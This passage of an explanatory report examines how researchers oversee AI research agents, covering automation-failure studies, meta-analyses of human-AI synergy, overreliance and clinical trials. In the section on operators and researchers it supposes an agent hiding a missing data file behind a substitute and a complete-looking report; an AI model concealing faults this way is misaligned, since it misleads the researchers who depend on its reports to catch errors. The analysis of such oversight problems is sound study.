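The two are equal when 142*p* = 2, a failure rate of about 1.4%, or one job in 71. Below that rate, high automation is the better choice for the lab. Above about 2.6%, it is worse than having no agent at all, while low automation remains worthwhile until one job in six fails.

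The lab may find it hard to tell whether the agent's failure rate is above or below 1.4%. An agent that fails on 2% of jobs still has a 13% chance of completing 100 jobs without a failure. A clean record over 100 jobs is therefore only modest evidence for the more automated set-up, even if the lab would have noticed any failure.

Instead of making failures rarer, the lab could reduce the time lost to each one. If it halved the loss under high automation to 75 hours, the break-even rate would rise to about 3%. Wickens describes a possible way to do this, tested in a simulation of air traffic control. In the simulation, 48 people with experience of the work used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of reliable advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would put an aircraft in another's path. People resolved far fewer conflicts at this first failure than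 they had before, but the drop was much smaller for the half who had an extra display showing the aircraft's altitudes from the side. The display also helped slightly in routine work. Wickens hopes that this kind of transparency can help people handle failures without making routine work worse, though the experiments did not test what happens when the display itself is wrong.

*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) later tested something similar in an air traffic simulation. Highlighting the aircraft that might be in conflict helped people catch the failures of a more advanced aid. When the highlighting also failed, people missed more of the advanced aid's failures, apparently because they had let the highlighting direct their attention. This matters for research agents because the same agent often produces both a result and the summary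 that a researcher uses to check it. If the agent has misread the data, the summary may be wrong in the same way as the result.

### From operators to researchers

Researchers who review an agent's work have some of the operator's problems. After 90 clean reports, it is hard to read the 91st with full attention. A researcher who did not choose the experiments may not know why the agent abandoned one line of work, or which odd result it explained away. Agents can also hide faults, as automatic controllers do. If a data file is missing, an agent might use a substitute and deliver a complete report, whereas stopping with an error message would have revealed the problem. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail in obvious ways, and that advice applies well to agents.

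Loss of skill probably carries over too, although the skills are different. An operator needs a fine sense of timing, whereas a researcher needs to recognise an implausible number or a badly chosen comparison, which people learn largely by doing the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and warns that newcomers may never acquire the knowledge they need to step in. Experts may also rely too much on an agent, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer works in an unfamiliar language. Agents also make it easy for people to take on work they never had the skills to judge. In an example from *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a project manager hands technical design to an agent and judges its proposals by budget and schedule, but lacks the engineering background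 to tell whether the design is secure.

Researchers mostly don't face the time pressure that pilots do, because they can usually pause an agent, reread its code and run the analysis again. Bainbridge concluded that people "working without time-pressure can be impressive problem solvers" and that the difficulty lay in having to act quickly. The 150-hour failure in the example would therefore come more from discovering the error late than from recovering slowly. Agents that control laboratory equipment are an exception, since a reaction may overheat while the researcher is still reading the log.

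Errors are also harder for researchers to spot than for plant operators. A plant has target values, so a display can show that a temperature is too high. Nobody knows in advance what a new experiment should find, and a false result can look exactly like a true one. In the breakdowns studied in the 18 experiments, by contrast, the automation stopped and people had to take over. Onnasch and colleagues counted unknowingly following wrong advice under situation awareness. For a researcher reviewing a plausible report, the awareness result (−.294, from 11 experiments with inconsistent results) may therefore be a closer guide than the recovery result, though it combines such errors with questionnaires and other measures.

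Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes decisions because it makes them better than people, the person monitoring it can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable. To check them in detail, the person needs the computer to use methods and a pace that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. A lab faces the same choice between efficiency and detailed checking when its agent could run 40 comparisons overnight but the researcher can follow the reasoning behind only five.

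Bainbridge suggested that operators maintain their skills by taking manual control for a short period in each shift or, where that was impossible, by practising on a simulator. Researchers can practise more easily, because designing and running one comparison in twenty by hand takes only a little extra time and mistakes don't endanger a plant.

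## Do people and AI together beat the better of the two alone?

Labs keep researchers involved in an agent's work to guard against breakdowns, and usually also because they hope the two will produce better results together than either would alone. Hundreds of experiments have compared people using AI with people working alone, and a smaller number have also tested the AI alone. On average, people do better with AI than without it, but the combination does worse than the better of the two working alone.

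### Augmentation and synergy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the main meta-analysis of the subject, defines *augmentation* as a person and an AI system doing better together than the person does alone. It defines *synergy* as the two doing better together than either does alone. An earlier draft called augmentation "weak synergy". According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer objected that Google and PowerPoint are technically also stronger tools that improve a weaker person's performance, and that synergy should benefit both partners.

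Suppose the lab from the maths-training project goes back to 100 old comparisons whose true results it now knows, and asks of each whether the gain was real. Alone, the researcher answers 70 correctly and the agent 80. If their errors are unrelated, the answers overlap like this:

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher right | 56 | 14 |
| Researcher wrong | 24 | 6 |

With a yes-or-no question, the person and the agent disagree in 38 cases (24 + 14), and their joint score depends on whose answer they choose in those cases. If they tossed a coin each time, they would get about 19 right and score about 75. If they chose correctly in 22, they would score 78, which is augmentation without synergy. They need at least 25 to beat the agent, and choosing correctly in all 38 would give them 94.

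*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) defines synergy in the same way for yes-or-no decisions. A combination therefore beats the AI only if it corrects more of the AI's errors than it adds. In the example, a score of 78 could mean that the researcher corrected 10 of the agent's errors and wrongly overruled it 12 times.

People and AI have less room for synergy if they make the same mistakes. King warns that they may, because both often rely on the same literature, data sets and conventional assumptions. If the researcher and the agent still scored 70 and 80 but disagreed in only 16 cases, their joint score could be no higher than 83, even if they picked the right answer every time they disagreed.

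### Putting different experiments on one scale

One experiment might score doctors on diagnoses and another might score students on essays. To combine such results, Vaccaro and colleagues convert each into Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group means in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

*M*₁ is the mean score of the combination and *M*₂ is the mean of whatever it is up against. For augmentation that is the person alone, and for synergy it is the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The pooled standard deviation *s* measures how widely scores vary within the groups:

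*s* = √[((*n*₁ − 1)*s*₁² + (*n*₂ − 1)*s*₂²) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2)]

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes and *s*₁ and *s*₂ their standard deviations. The correction *J* is approximately 1 − 3/(4(*n*₁ + *n*₂) − 9). It is needed because small samples tend to exaggerate standardised differences.

Suppose 20 researchers working alone average 70 correct answers, 20 others working with the agent average 78, and the standard deviation is 10 in both groups. *J* is then 0.98, and *g* for augmentation is 0.98 × 8/10, or about 0.78. If the agent alone scores 80, with the same spread and sample size, *g* for synergy is about −0.20. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. But *g* also depends on how much people's scores vary. If the standard deviation were 5, the same eight-point gain would give a *g* of 1.57, so readers need to know the spread to convert a pooled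 *g* into percentage points.

One problem with averaging the values of *g* is that the experiments tested different people, tasks and AI systems, so there is no reason to expect that they all measured the same true effect. A *random-effects* model allows the true effect to differ between experiments and estimates how much it differs.

The other problem is that one experiment often produces several effect sizes. If a lab tests four versions of an agent against the same 20 unaided researchers, and those 20 happen to do badly that day, all four versions will look better as a result. Counting them as four independent results would make the evidence seem stronger than it is. The *three-level* model therefore separates the chance error in each effect size, the variation among effect sizes within an experiment, and the variation between experiments. This matters for the 2024 analysis, which had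 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, an average of about 3.5 per experiment.

### Two meta-analyses with the same pattern

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 met these criteria. Most of the AI systems in the qualifying papers were not generative.

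Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone returned to the question with generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents for most of the searching and data extraction. The October release covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier set. This time, experiments only had to report results for people alone and people with AI, not AI alone, so there is far more data on augmentation than on synergy.

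| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, *g* (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Synergy, *g* (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |
| Synergy without outliers | −0.25 | −0.20 |

The shortfall seems to have persisted through a large change in the technology, at roughly a fifth to a third of a standard deviation. The difference between −0.23 and −0.35 does not establish that people combine worse with generative AI than with older systems, because the intervals overlap a good deal and the order reverses without outliers.

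In the 2024 data, people and AI together did somewhat better on average than the AI alone (*g* = 0.30), although the interval, −0.03 to 0.62, just includes zero. The figure for synergy is still negative because it compares the combination with whichever partner was better alone, which was sometimes the AI and sometimes the people. The combination typically performed well above the weaker partner (*g* = 1.14) and a little below the stronger.

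The advice to use the better partner alone is useful only to a lab that has tested both the researcher and the agent and knows which is better. Going by the 2024 averages, a lab that picked between them at random would do worse than a lab that combined them, because the combination beat people alone by 0.64 and AI alone by 0.30.

### What an average means for one lab

Both analyses report very high heterogeneity, measured by *I*², the percentage of the variation in effect sizes that sampling error does not explain. For synergy, *I*² was 97.7% in 2024 and 93.8% in the update. For augmentation, it was 93.8% and 92.9%. Almost all of the variation therefore reflects real differences in effect, with some combinations of people and AI working much better than others.

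The estimated variance of the true effects shows how far apart they are, which *I*², as a percentage, does not. In the 2024 analysis, this variance was 1.19 for synergy, a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the true effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie roughly between −2.4 and 1.9. The much narrower interval in the table, −0.39 to −0.07, shows only how precisely we know the *average* effect. A lab that pairs a researcher with an agent could see an effect anywhere in the wider range, from a very large loss to a very large gain.

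On the same assumption, about 42% of combinations would achieve synergy. A direct count gives a similar share, with 140 of the 315 effect sizes (44%) from decision tasks scored by accuracy being positive. Augmentation is more likely, with a range of about −0.6 to 1.9 and roughly 84% of true effects above zero.

Outcomes vary across recent experiments. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with help from a language model scored 0.534, about 10% higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of the two alone. A conventional ordering algorithm supplied recommendations in every condition, so the gain came from pairing people with the model rather than from the algorithm.

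Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, and people working with GPT-4o beat both. They even improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, which choosing between two finished answers could not achieve. (Riedl and Weidmann use "synergy" for the gain from the joint process and measure it mainly against people alone. Most of their headline figures, such as an average gain of 24 percentage points with GPT-4o, therefore describe augmentation as defined here.)

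In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians with AI suggestions diagnosed cases more accurately than unaided clinicians but less accurately than the AI alone. The correct diagnosis was among the top three in 37.2% of cases for unaided clinicians, 57.5% for clinicians with AI suggestions, and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues traced part of the variation to the partners' relative ability, the kind of task and possibly how they divided it. In 2024 they found that showing people the AI's explanations or confidence had no significant effect on synergy. Much of the variation remains unexplained. The pooled average is a reasonable starting guess for a lab with no information about its own case, but the results of a small test on its own work should soon outweigh it.

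### Is the comparison fair?

Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the update tested the AI alone, and they may differ from the rest. Researchers may include an AI-only condition when they already suspect that the AI is strong, which would make synergy look rarer than it is, or when a task has clear right answers that make it easy to score. The 2024 analysis has the same problem, because it excluded every experiment that lacked this condition.

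Studies that leave out an AI-only condition tend to make the combination look better. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* counted positive findings in 121 of 140 evaluations that compared human-AI teams with human-only practice. The count includes user acceptance and efficiency as well as accuracy, and the review cautions against treating it as an estimate of effectiveness. These comparisons also don't show whether the AI would have done better alone.

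A subtler complaint is that the baseline for synergy is the larger of two measured means, which favours lucky measurements. Suppose the researcher and the agent each have a true accuracy of 75%, measured with a standard error of two percentage points. The higher of the two measured means will average about 76.1%, so a combination with the same true accuracy would look more than a point worse than that baseline. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that gap is a *g* of about −0.11, or half of the 2024 result.

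But this bias is large only when the partners are nearly equal. If one is truly five points better, it almost always gets the higher measured score too, and the bias falls below a tenth of a point. In the 2024 data, the partners were usually far apart. The combination was 0.23 standard deviations below the better partner and 1.14 above the worse one, so the average gap between them was around 1.4. The choice of baseline therefore probably explains only a small part of the average shortfall, though it could hide synergy in experiments where the partners were closely matched. The bias also makes the inventory result a little more convincing, because the combination there beat a baseline that was, if anything, too high.

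Results also depend by chance on which questions an experiment uses. Some experiments in the 2024 analysis scored people on 500 images and others on only 15. Somebody who would get 75% of all such images right could easily score 65% or 85% on a set of 15. The meta-analytic model weights experiments by the variation across participants, so an experiment with many participants and few questions can look more precise than it is. Riedl and Weidmann show that this can change a conclusion by reanalysing a 2021 experiment in which teams had beaten their best member on three tasks. When they treated the questions as a sample from a larger pool, the result held for two tasks that involved classifying the sentiment of a text, but not for a logical reasoning test. This kind of error can create false synergy as easily as it can hide real synergy, so it gives more reason to distrust single experiments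 than to expect the average to move in one direction.

The main worry about the augmentation result is publication bias. If journals prefer positive results, small experiments get published mostly when they happen to find large effects. In both analyses, smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, which is a warning sign of this bias. A standard correction method added no missing experiments in the update, but Vaccaro and colleagues concede that this does not rule out bias. The true average gain over people alone may well be below 0.53. Neither analysis found significant evidence of the same pattern for synergy, and publication bias would in any case have raised the synergy estimate.

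Averages can also obscure the main reason for keeping a person involved. One of the journal's reviewers argued that people supervise algorithms in medicine or software because of rare, serious errors, which barely affect average accuracy. Suppose an agent alone makes 5 errors in 100 jobs, of which four lose 10 hours each and one loses 150. With a researcher involved, the number of errors rises to 7, but the researcher always catches the serious kind, so each error loses only 10 hours. The combination is less accurate (93% against 95%) but loses 70 hours instead of 190. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and recommended measures that weight errors by their severity. Their result still holds for average performance, but it can't show that removing the person would be safe, or that the person would catch the serious errors. The evidence on recovery from automation failures gives some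 reason to doubt that they would.

Finally, the 2024 analysis required scores for each partner alone, which ruled out tasks that neither could do without the other. For example, a biologist who cannot program and an agent that cannot handle a pipette might together complete a study that neither could do alone. That would be a clear case of synergy, but the analysis's 370 effect sizes include no such cases.

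### Clinicians and creative work

Narrower meta-analyses of medicine and creative work give some idea of how far the pattern extends to skilled or open-ended work. In medicine, as in research, trained people interpret incomplete evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians using language models with clinicians alone, and could pool just two or three for any outcome.

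Clinicians with AI scored 4.9 percentage points higher on combined measures of diagnosis and management (95% interval 0.7 to 9.1), a statistically significant average from two studies. However, the range for a new setting runs from 32 points worse to 41 points better, so AI could help or hurt substantially there. For diagnostic accuracy alone, clinicians with AI were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the interval of 0.08 to 32.74 includes both a large drop and a large gain. There was no overall difference in time. Documentation quality improved while factual error rates stayed at about 26% to 36%, so people who judge a document by how well it reads could miss the errors.

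Wang and colleagues also found that clinicians with AI did not always beat the AI alone in the studies that tested both. The nephrology trial's report describes two earlier trials with similar results. In one, access to a language model raised clinicians' scores by a statistically insignificant 2 points, while the model alone was 16 points ahead. In the other, two ways of working with AI raised accuracy from 75% to 82% and 85%, compared with 90% for the AI alone. A larger meta-analysis of 52 clinical studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that the two together beat both the clinicians alone and the AI alone less often than expected. The medical evidence therefore fits the general pattern, though there is too little evidence on language models to add much support.

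Creative work is closer to the early stages of research, where there may be no right answer to choose. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants, on tasks that ranged from unusual uses for a brick to stories and research proposals. They found:

| Comparison | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity of AI against people | −0.05 | −0.26 to 0.16 |
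| Creativity of people with AI against people alone | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.53 |
| Diversity of ideas from people with AI against people alone | −0.86 | −1.33 to −0.40 |

The near-tie between AI and people is uncertain. Studies favourable to AI seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this moved the estimate to 0.36 in the AI's favour. The same correction did not change the gain for people with AI, but the confidence interval for that gain only just excludes zero. Holzner and colleagues did not pool comparisons between people with AI and AI alone, so their result concerns augmentation and does not establish whether there is synergy.

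The gain was also concentrated among laypeople (*g* = 0.65). Participants with an academic background showed none (*g* = −0.06, interval −0.48 to 0.37). Many of them were probably students rather than working scientists, but the result is not encouraging for a lab that hopes an agent will improve its researchers' ideas.

The loss of diversity was estimated from six comparisons in four studies, so its size is uncertain, but diversity still fell whichever comparison Holzner and colleagues left out. This loss could matter more in research than the gain in creativity. If 50 labs ask similar agents what to try next, each may get a slightly better idea than it would have alone, but many may get the same idea. An experiment that scores each person separately would measure the improvements but miss the duplication.

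### From short tasks to long projects

Most of the pooled experiments had little in common with a research project. In the 2024 analysis, 336 of the 370 effect sizes came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options or gave a number, and in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Participants answered one case after another, and the experimenters already knew the correct answers. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, a 2026 article in the journal BMJ Digital Health & AI, makes a similar criticism of medical tests in which AI alone beats doctors using AI, arguing that they isolate complex reasoning but do not cover the breadth of practice.

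The results should carry over best to the parts of a project that resemble these tasks, which are short judgements with a right answer. Examples are deciding whether a three-point gain is real, whether a paper meets the criteria for a review, or whether a plot shows a faulty sensor. Researchers will probably make these judgements better with an agent than without one, but the two together may not beat the agent alone. A lab can check by scoring the researcher, the agent and the two together on old cases, as in the example of the 100 comparisons.

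The results are much less informative about choosing a research question or deciding to abandon one, because nobody has an answer key for these decisions and there may be no AI-only condition if the agent cannot finish the project. The experiments are also too short for anyone to learn much. The October update explicitly excludes effects on learning and on whether people keep their skills, which over a two-year project could outweigh a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation on today's task. Scoring only accuracy also leaves out the researcher's time, which is wasted if the combination merely matches the agent.

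The largest difference is probably that a project gives people time to find and repair mistakes. Suppose a project needs ten correct decisions in a row. The agent alone gets each one right 80% of the time, and the researcher and agent together 78%, as in the earlier example. With no repairs, the agent gets all ten right 11% of the time and the combination 8%, so the small disadvantage on each decision compounds. Now suppose the agent alone notices and fixes a quarter of its wrong decisions before they do harm, while the combination fixes half. The agent's chance of success rises to 20% and the combination's to 31%.

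A one-shot experiment would measure the 80% and the 78% but not the repairs, which decide the outcome here. However, the repair rates are invented. The combination stays ahead only if it fixes at least about a third of its wrong decisions, and a researcher who has just read 90 clean reports may not fix that many.

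## Why can adding a person to a stronger AI make the result worse?

The small average loss from combining people with AI is an average of two opposite results. Vaccaro and colleagues split their 2024 data by whether people or the AI had done better alone. Where people were stronger, the combination beat people alone by *g* = 0.46 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.66). Where the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone by *g* = 0.54 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.71).

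Part of the reason is that the person nearly always made the final decision. They could match their own solo score by ignoring the AI. To be sure of matching a stronger AI, they would have to accept all its answers, including those that look wrong to them, and few people do that. Another reason, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

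### Fake reviews and birds

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) asked online workers to label 30 items each, with or without an AI's answers. Some judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and others sorted photographs of birds into ten species. The AI was a mock-up that gave 22 right answers out of 30 (73%), but the workers were told it was 90% accurate.

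| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People did better with the AI on both tasks, but the reviewers would have done better still by copying it.

The last column seems to come from a version of the experiment in which people also saw warnings. On ten of the 30 items, a note gave the AI's accuracy on that kind of item, which was only 20% or 40%. People who saw the AI's answers without these notes did not score significantly higher than unaided people on either task. A third task, with satellite images, also suggests that AI help doesn't always improve results when people are stronger. People scored about 90% alone, and the AI's help made no significant difference with or without the notes.

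The warnings also make the reviewers' result look worse. If an adviser is right 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question, doing the opposite is right 80% of the time. A worker with no ability to judge reviews could have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%, by accepting the AI's answer on the 20 items without a warning and reversing it on the other ten. Cabrera and colleagues think the reviewers did not know what to do with the warnings. The bird-watchers made better use of the warnings. People who saw only the AI's answers were worse at telling two kinds of woodpecker apart than people with no AI, and the warnings removed this loss.

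### Settling disagreements

As in the example of the 100 old comparisons, a person and an AI who keep every yes-or-no answer they agree on have a joint accuracy that depends on *q*, the share of disagreements that the person settles correctly:

joint accuracy = P(both right) + *q* × P(exactly one right)

If the reviewers' errors are independent of the AI's, both are right on 0.55 × 0.73 = 0.40 of the reviews, and exactly one is right on (0.55 × 0.27) + (0.45 × 0.73) = 0.48. To match the AI's 73%, the reviewers would need a *q* of (0.73 − 0.40)/0.48, or about 0.69. Their joint score of 69% implies a *q* of (0.69 − 0.40)/0.48, or about 0.60.

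The reviewers scored 69%, above the 64% that coin tosses would have given. This doesn't show that they could tell when the AI was wrong, because someone who sided with the AI in a random 78% of disagreements would have scored the same.

The formula fits the bird task only roughly, because with ten species both partners can give different wrong answers. Under the same assumptions, the bird-watchers needed a *q* of 0.61 to match their solo score and achieved about 0.86.

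The same arithmetic shows why a better AI is harder to improve on. In 100 reviews, only the AI would be right about 33 times and only the person about 15 times, a ratio of 2.2 to 1. To improve on the AI's results, the person therefore has to be more than 2.2 times as likely to overrule it in the cases where only the person is right as in the cases where only the AI is right. If their errors are independent, this ratio equals the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's. For a researcher who is right 70% of the time and an agent that is right 95% of the time, it is (0.95/0.05)/(0.70/0.30), or about 8. A researcher who improves one agent's results can therefore make a better agent's results worse, even with the same judgement.

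### When errors overlap

Independent errors are more plausible here than usual because Cabrera and colleagues scripted the AI's errors. A real AI and a person often get the same items wrong. The table holds the reviewers at 55%, the AI at 73% and the joint score at 69%, and varies only how much the errors overlap.

| Out of 100 reviews | Independent errors | Some overlap | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
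| Both right | 40 | 48 | 55 |
| Only the person right | 15 | 7 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 33 | 25 | 18 |
| *q* needed to match the AI | 0.69 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| *q* implied by a joint score of 69% | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Best possible joint score | 88% | 80% | 73% |

The more the person's errors overlap with the AI's, the more often the AI is right when they disagree. Once the AI is right in every disagreement, even perfect judgement about whom to trust can only match the AI's accuracy. A lab can measure the overlap from past work if it recorded the researcher's answer before the researcher saw the agent's.

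### Trusting too much and too little

*Overreliance* is accepting AI output that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting output that is right. Both lower *q*. Telling people to trust the AI more reduces underreliance but increases overreliance, and telling them to be sceptical does the reverse. Both decrease only if people get better at distinguishing right output from wrong.

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) collects several reasons why people rely on AI at the wrong times. People misjudge their own ability compared with the AI's, some are biased against its advice, and others begin to imitate it even when it is wrong.

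The medical review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. The review also reports that junior and non-specialist staff agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when output is difficult to check. This last finding is worrying for research, where a result can take longer to check than to produce.

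But expertise doesn't ensure a gain. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, language models' lists of possible diagnoses helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists. The benefit was much smaller when the models' output was biased.

Overreliance may be milder in ordinary practice than in experiments designed to provoke it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that checked for signs that physicians were adopting the chatbot's assessments. An automatic classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. The physicians were therefore probably not copying its assessments wholesale, but this method could easily miss a physician who occasionally accepted a bad suggestion.

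### Physicians with GPT-4

The best-known case of a strong AI that barely helped its users is a trial from late 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and half had only the usual sources. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis.

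In the trial mentioned earlier, access to a language model added only 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). The median score was 76% for people with GPT-4, 74% for people without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

The trial can't show that the physicians saw the right answers and rejected them. For the AI-only condition, the researchers refined a prompt in advance and gave the model the whole case. The physicians had a chatbot but no training in using it, and 14 of the 50 had used one at most once before. Some may never have obtained the answer that scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest poor prompting as one explanation, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations.

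A follow-up trial a year later, reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), made sure that clinicians saw a full analysis. It used the same cases and scoring with a customised GPT-4, which analysed each case, compared its analysis with the clinician's and commented on the differences. Among the 70 clinicians, scores were 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did, up from 75% without AI. When clinicians revised their own answers after seeing the AI's, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

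The paper gives the AI's score on its own as 87% in one place and 90% in another, and neither workflow differed significantly from the AI alone. The better workflow therefore seems to have removed most of the shortfall without making clinicians and AI together better than the AI alone. Comparing separate trials is risky, though, because clinicians in the second may have been more used to chatbots.

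In the workflow where the clinician went first, Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering the clinician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. When the AI relies on the clinician's answer, the two are more likely to make the same errors.

Later trials have mostly found some benefit from giving clinicians access to AI. The simulation study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a modest improvement in a trial of patient-care decisions, and evidence that training and structured workflows help more. In the 2026 nephrology trial, GPT-5 raised clinicians' accuracy substantially, but it still did much better alone than they did with its help. Goh and colleagues' finding that access made almost no difference is therefore partly out of date, but the gap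 between assisted clinicians and the AI alone has lasted longer.

### What would guarantee a gain?

Hemmer and colleagues separate the *potential* for complementarity, which is how much better a team could do than its better member, from the *effect*, which is how much better it actually does. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, the fake-review teams could have beaten their better member by at least 15 points (88% against 73%), but they did 4 points worse. The potential comes from differences in what the partners know or in how well they process it. In one experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, people and an AI estimated house prices from tabular data, but only the people could also see a photograph of the house. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone.

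In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out how similar in ability a person and a machine must be to make a good pair. They collected nearly 29,000 judgements from 145 people on distorted photographs and had five neural networks classify the same images. They then used a statistical model to combine the answers in pairs, and tested whether a person and a machine together did better than both a pair of people and a pair of machines. This standard differs from synergy because it compares pairs only with other pairs.

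In their model, a pair's accuracy rises with a quantity *r*. Let *H* and *M* stand for how strongly the person's and the machine's scores favour the right answer, relative to the noise in them, and let ρ be the correlation between the two partners' scores. Then:

- A person and a machine: *r*² = (*H*² + *M*² − 2ρ*HM*) / (1 − ρ²)
- Two similar machines: *r*² = 2*M*² / (1 + ρ)
- Two similar people: *r*² = 2*H*² / (1 + ρ)

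Correlations were about 0.4 between people and machines, but about 0.7 between two people or two machines. The lower correlation gives a mixed pair an advantage, which it loses if one partner is much weaker. With the correlations Steyvers and colleagues used for their predictions (0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for people and 0.71 for machines), a mixed pair outperforms both other kinds of pair only if *H* is between about 0.72 and 1.27 times *M*.

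In this model, a weaker person may add nothing to a stronger machine but cannot make the result worse, because for a mixed pair *r*² exceeds *M*² by (*H* − ρ*M*)² / (1 − ρ²), which is never negative. The weaker partner's information does no harm when it is weighted correctly, so the losses in real experiments must come from how people and AI combine their answers. The statistical model could weight that information correctly because it was trained on images with known true labels.

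Without such data, no rule for combining the answers is safe. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, considered partners who each give a probability that the answer is yes. The partners are *calibrated*, meaning that when one of them gives 60%, the answer is yes in exactly 60% of those cases. A fixed rule, such as averaging, converts the probabilities into a decision. Peng and colleagues proved that any rule that does at least as well as the less accurate partner in every possible situation must in effect always follow the same partner.

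A hypothetical example shows how a sensible rule can fail. The researcher and the agent from the maths-training project each estimate the probability that the gain in a comparison is real.

| Comparisons | Researcher's estimate | Agent's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60% | 20% | Real |
| 15 | 20% | 60% | Real |
| 60 | 20% | 20% | Not real |
| 10 | 60% | 60% | Not real |

Suppose a person and an AI each estimate the probability that the gain is real in 100 comparisons, and both are calibrated. Each gives 60% to 25 comparisons, of which 15 have a real gain, and 20% to the other 75, of which 15 have a real gain. Alone, each gets 75 out of 100 right. They disagree on 30 comparisons, and the gain is real in exactly those 30. If they average their estimates or follow whoever is more confident, they answer "not real" in all 30, and their score drops to 60. Anyone who had kept a record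 of both sets of estimates could see this pattern and score 100.

The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show that such patterns are common. It also leaves out anything a researcher learns by reading the agent's reasoning. It does show that good self-knowledge on both sides doesn't guarantee a good combined result. Peng and colleagues find that the methods that do work rely either on independent errors, which nobody can guarantee between a person and an AI, or on data about how the partners' answers relate to each other and to the truth. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) uses the second approach with language models, estimating the correlation between partners from data.

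The one exception is a calibrated partner who is completely certain. That partner is always right, so it is safe to let them overrule the other. This is not safe with a partner who is 95% sure, because that partner may be right less than 95% of the time in the cases where the other disagrees.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Many designers have tried to help people judge AI output by showing them the AI's explanations or confidence. In the 2024 analysis, neither had a significant effect on augmentation or synergy. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with greater augmentation (*p* = 0.002). The text of the update doesn't report a result for confidence scores.

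The two findings on explanations may reflect a change in technology, since a language model can give reasons in ordinary prose. They may also be due to chance, because the update tested many moderators without correcting for multiple comparisons. Experiments with explanations may also differ from the others in ways that affect the results.

Even if the association is real, explanations may work by persuading people to follow the AI more often, without helping them spot its errors. Suppose an explanation persuaded the fake-review workers to side with the AI in 90% of disagreements instead of 78%, but left them no better at telling when it was wrong. Their score would rise from 69% to 71%. That is more augmentation, but persuasion alone could never raise their score above the AI's 73%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce overreliance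 and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

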